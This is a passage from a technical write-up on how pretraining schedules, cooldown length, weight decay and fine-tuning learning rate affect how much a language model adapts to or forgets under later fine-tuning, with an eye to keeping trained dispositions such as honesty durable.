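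| Pretraining schedule | Peak learning rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| WSD | 10⁻³ | 0.57 |
| Cosine | 10⁻³ | 0.88 |
| Cosine | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.10 |

(The first schedule is labeled linear in the setup description but WSD in the results.) Counting only the variation between the four runs, the gap between the first and last rows is about 3.5 standard errors, and the gap between the first two rows is less than two. All the scores are very low, so even the best of these models followed instructions poorly by this measure.

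Marin's explanation is that keeping the learning rate high for longer produces larger weights. Larger weights need larger updates before the model's behavior changes, so a fixed fine-tuning recipe changes such a model less. Raising the fine-tuning rate had solved much of the problem for the 8-billion-weight model. Yano and colleagues chose the best fine-tuning rate for each model, which may be why they did not see the problem.

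The AlpacaEval scores measure how well the models learned a new behavior, not how much they forgot. A model that learns less from a fixed fine-tuning recipe may also keep more of its existing dispositions. The WSD model's poor score could therefore be an advantage for a developer who wants a disposition to last, although the experiment did not test this.

Weight size also complicates measurements of sharpness. The same amount of noise changes larger weights proportionally less, so a model with larger weights can look less sharp. Comparing forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss, as Watts and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

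### Adapting easily and forgetting little

Researchers often call a model plastic if it adapts well to new training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) measured plasticity as a model's performance on a new task after fine-tuning on it. They pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks.

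The best weight decay for later fine-tuning was higher than the usual 0.1. On reasoning tasks, it was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. Before fine-tuning, the latter model had a slightly lower loss with a weight decay of 0.1 (2.609) than with 0.3 (2.621), but after fine-tuning, 0.3 gave better results.

Higher weight decay also reduced the gap between the model's loss on its training data and on new text, so the model had retained less of what was specific to its training documents. Han and colleagues connect this to a familiar trade-off, in which networks that learn new things more easily tend to forget old ones. In the example run with a 10 percent cooldown, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the last tenth's share from 14 to 36 percent.

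In safety training, one of the twelve tasks, models with higher weight decay learned to give less harmful answers. That responsiveness might also let later training make them less safe, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

The next table separates the two properties.

| Study | What varied in pretraining | What the study measured after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Watts and colleagues | Cooldown length, peak rate, optimizer | Forgetting at equal learning |
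| Rofin and colleagues | Checkpoint | Forgetting |
| Springer and colleagues | Number of tokens | Both |
| Yano and colleagues | Schedule | A mixture of both |
| Marin | Schedule and peak rate | Adapting |
| Han and colleagues | Weight decay | Adapting |

The first row matters most to a developer who wants a disposition to last. But forgetting there means higher loss on general text or lower benchmark scores, and all the results on forgetting concern capabilities. The safety task and the truthfulness test come closer to dispositions, but neither measured whether a disposition from pretraining survived.

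### The learning rate in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning learning rate also affects forgetting, and changing it takes much less compute than changing the pretraining schedule. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion weights at several constant rates on a set of assistant conversations. At the same training loss, models fine-tuned at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had changed more. On a second dataset, forgetting happened mostly at the start and then leveled off.

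Their explanation is that the change in a model's representations grows roughly in proportion to step size, while the improvement in loss grows more slowly because large steps begin to overshoot. Suppose a step of size s lowers the fine-tuning loss by s − ½hs², with a curvature h of 1. A step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095, and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. The larger step changes the model ten times as much for about five times the improvement, so reaching a given loss with large steps changes the model almost twice as much. A sharper model has a larger h and begins to overshoot at smaller steps, so a model with a full cooldown may need a lower fine-tuning rate.

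Rofin and colleagues recommend fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate that does not hurt performance on the fine-tuning task. Their experiments do not identify that rate, because they compared models by training loss, not by how well the models handled new conversations. A developer who releases a model's weights also cannot control the rate other people use to fine-tune it.

### Choosing a cooldown for a disposition

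The sharpness argument may not fully apply to dispositions. It depends on the slope of the loss being close to zero, which is roughly true for the whole pretraining mixture. But documents about honesty are a small part of that mixture, and the loss on them may still have a clear slope. If fine-tuning trains the model directly against honesty, most of the damage comes from that slope, and sharpness matters much less.

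Suppose that fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1 in a direction where the loss on the honesty documents has a slope of 0.5 and a curvature of 2. The slope adds 0.05 to the loss and the curvature adds 0.01. Halving the curvature would reduce the total increase by only 8 percent, but if the slope were zero, it would reduce the increase by half. A milder cooldown is therefore more likely to protect a disposition from unrelated fine-tuning than from contrary examples, such as the 164 that largely reversed the clerk's preference for its charter.

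A full cooldown makes sense if people will use the base model directly. If the model will go through a lot of post-training, the developer should compare cooldowns by the quality of the finished assistant, and a cooldown over 5 or 10 percent of the run is a reasonable place to start. Skipping the cooldown to preserve a disposition is harder to justify, because Yano and colleagues' scores don't show how much of the advantage of skipping it came from forgetting less.

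To test this, a developer could place the documents about conduct before the last 20 percent of a run with a constant learning rate, then branch off cooldowns over the last 20, 10 and 5 percent, and also keep the version with no cooldown for comparison. The three cooldowns together add 35 percent to the compute of one run, and a matched control needs the same branches. The fine-tuning learning rate should bring all the models to about the same loss.

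The developer should then compare what share of the documents' effect each model retains after ordinary post-training and after fine-tuning on contrary examples. If all the models retain about the same share, the developer can choose the cooldown that gives the best assistant.
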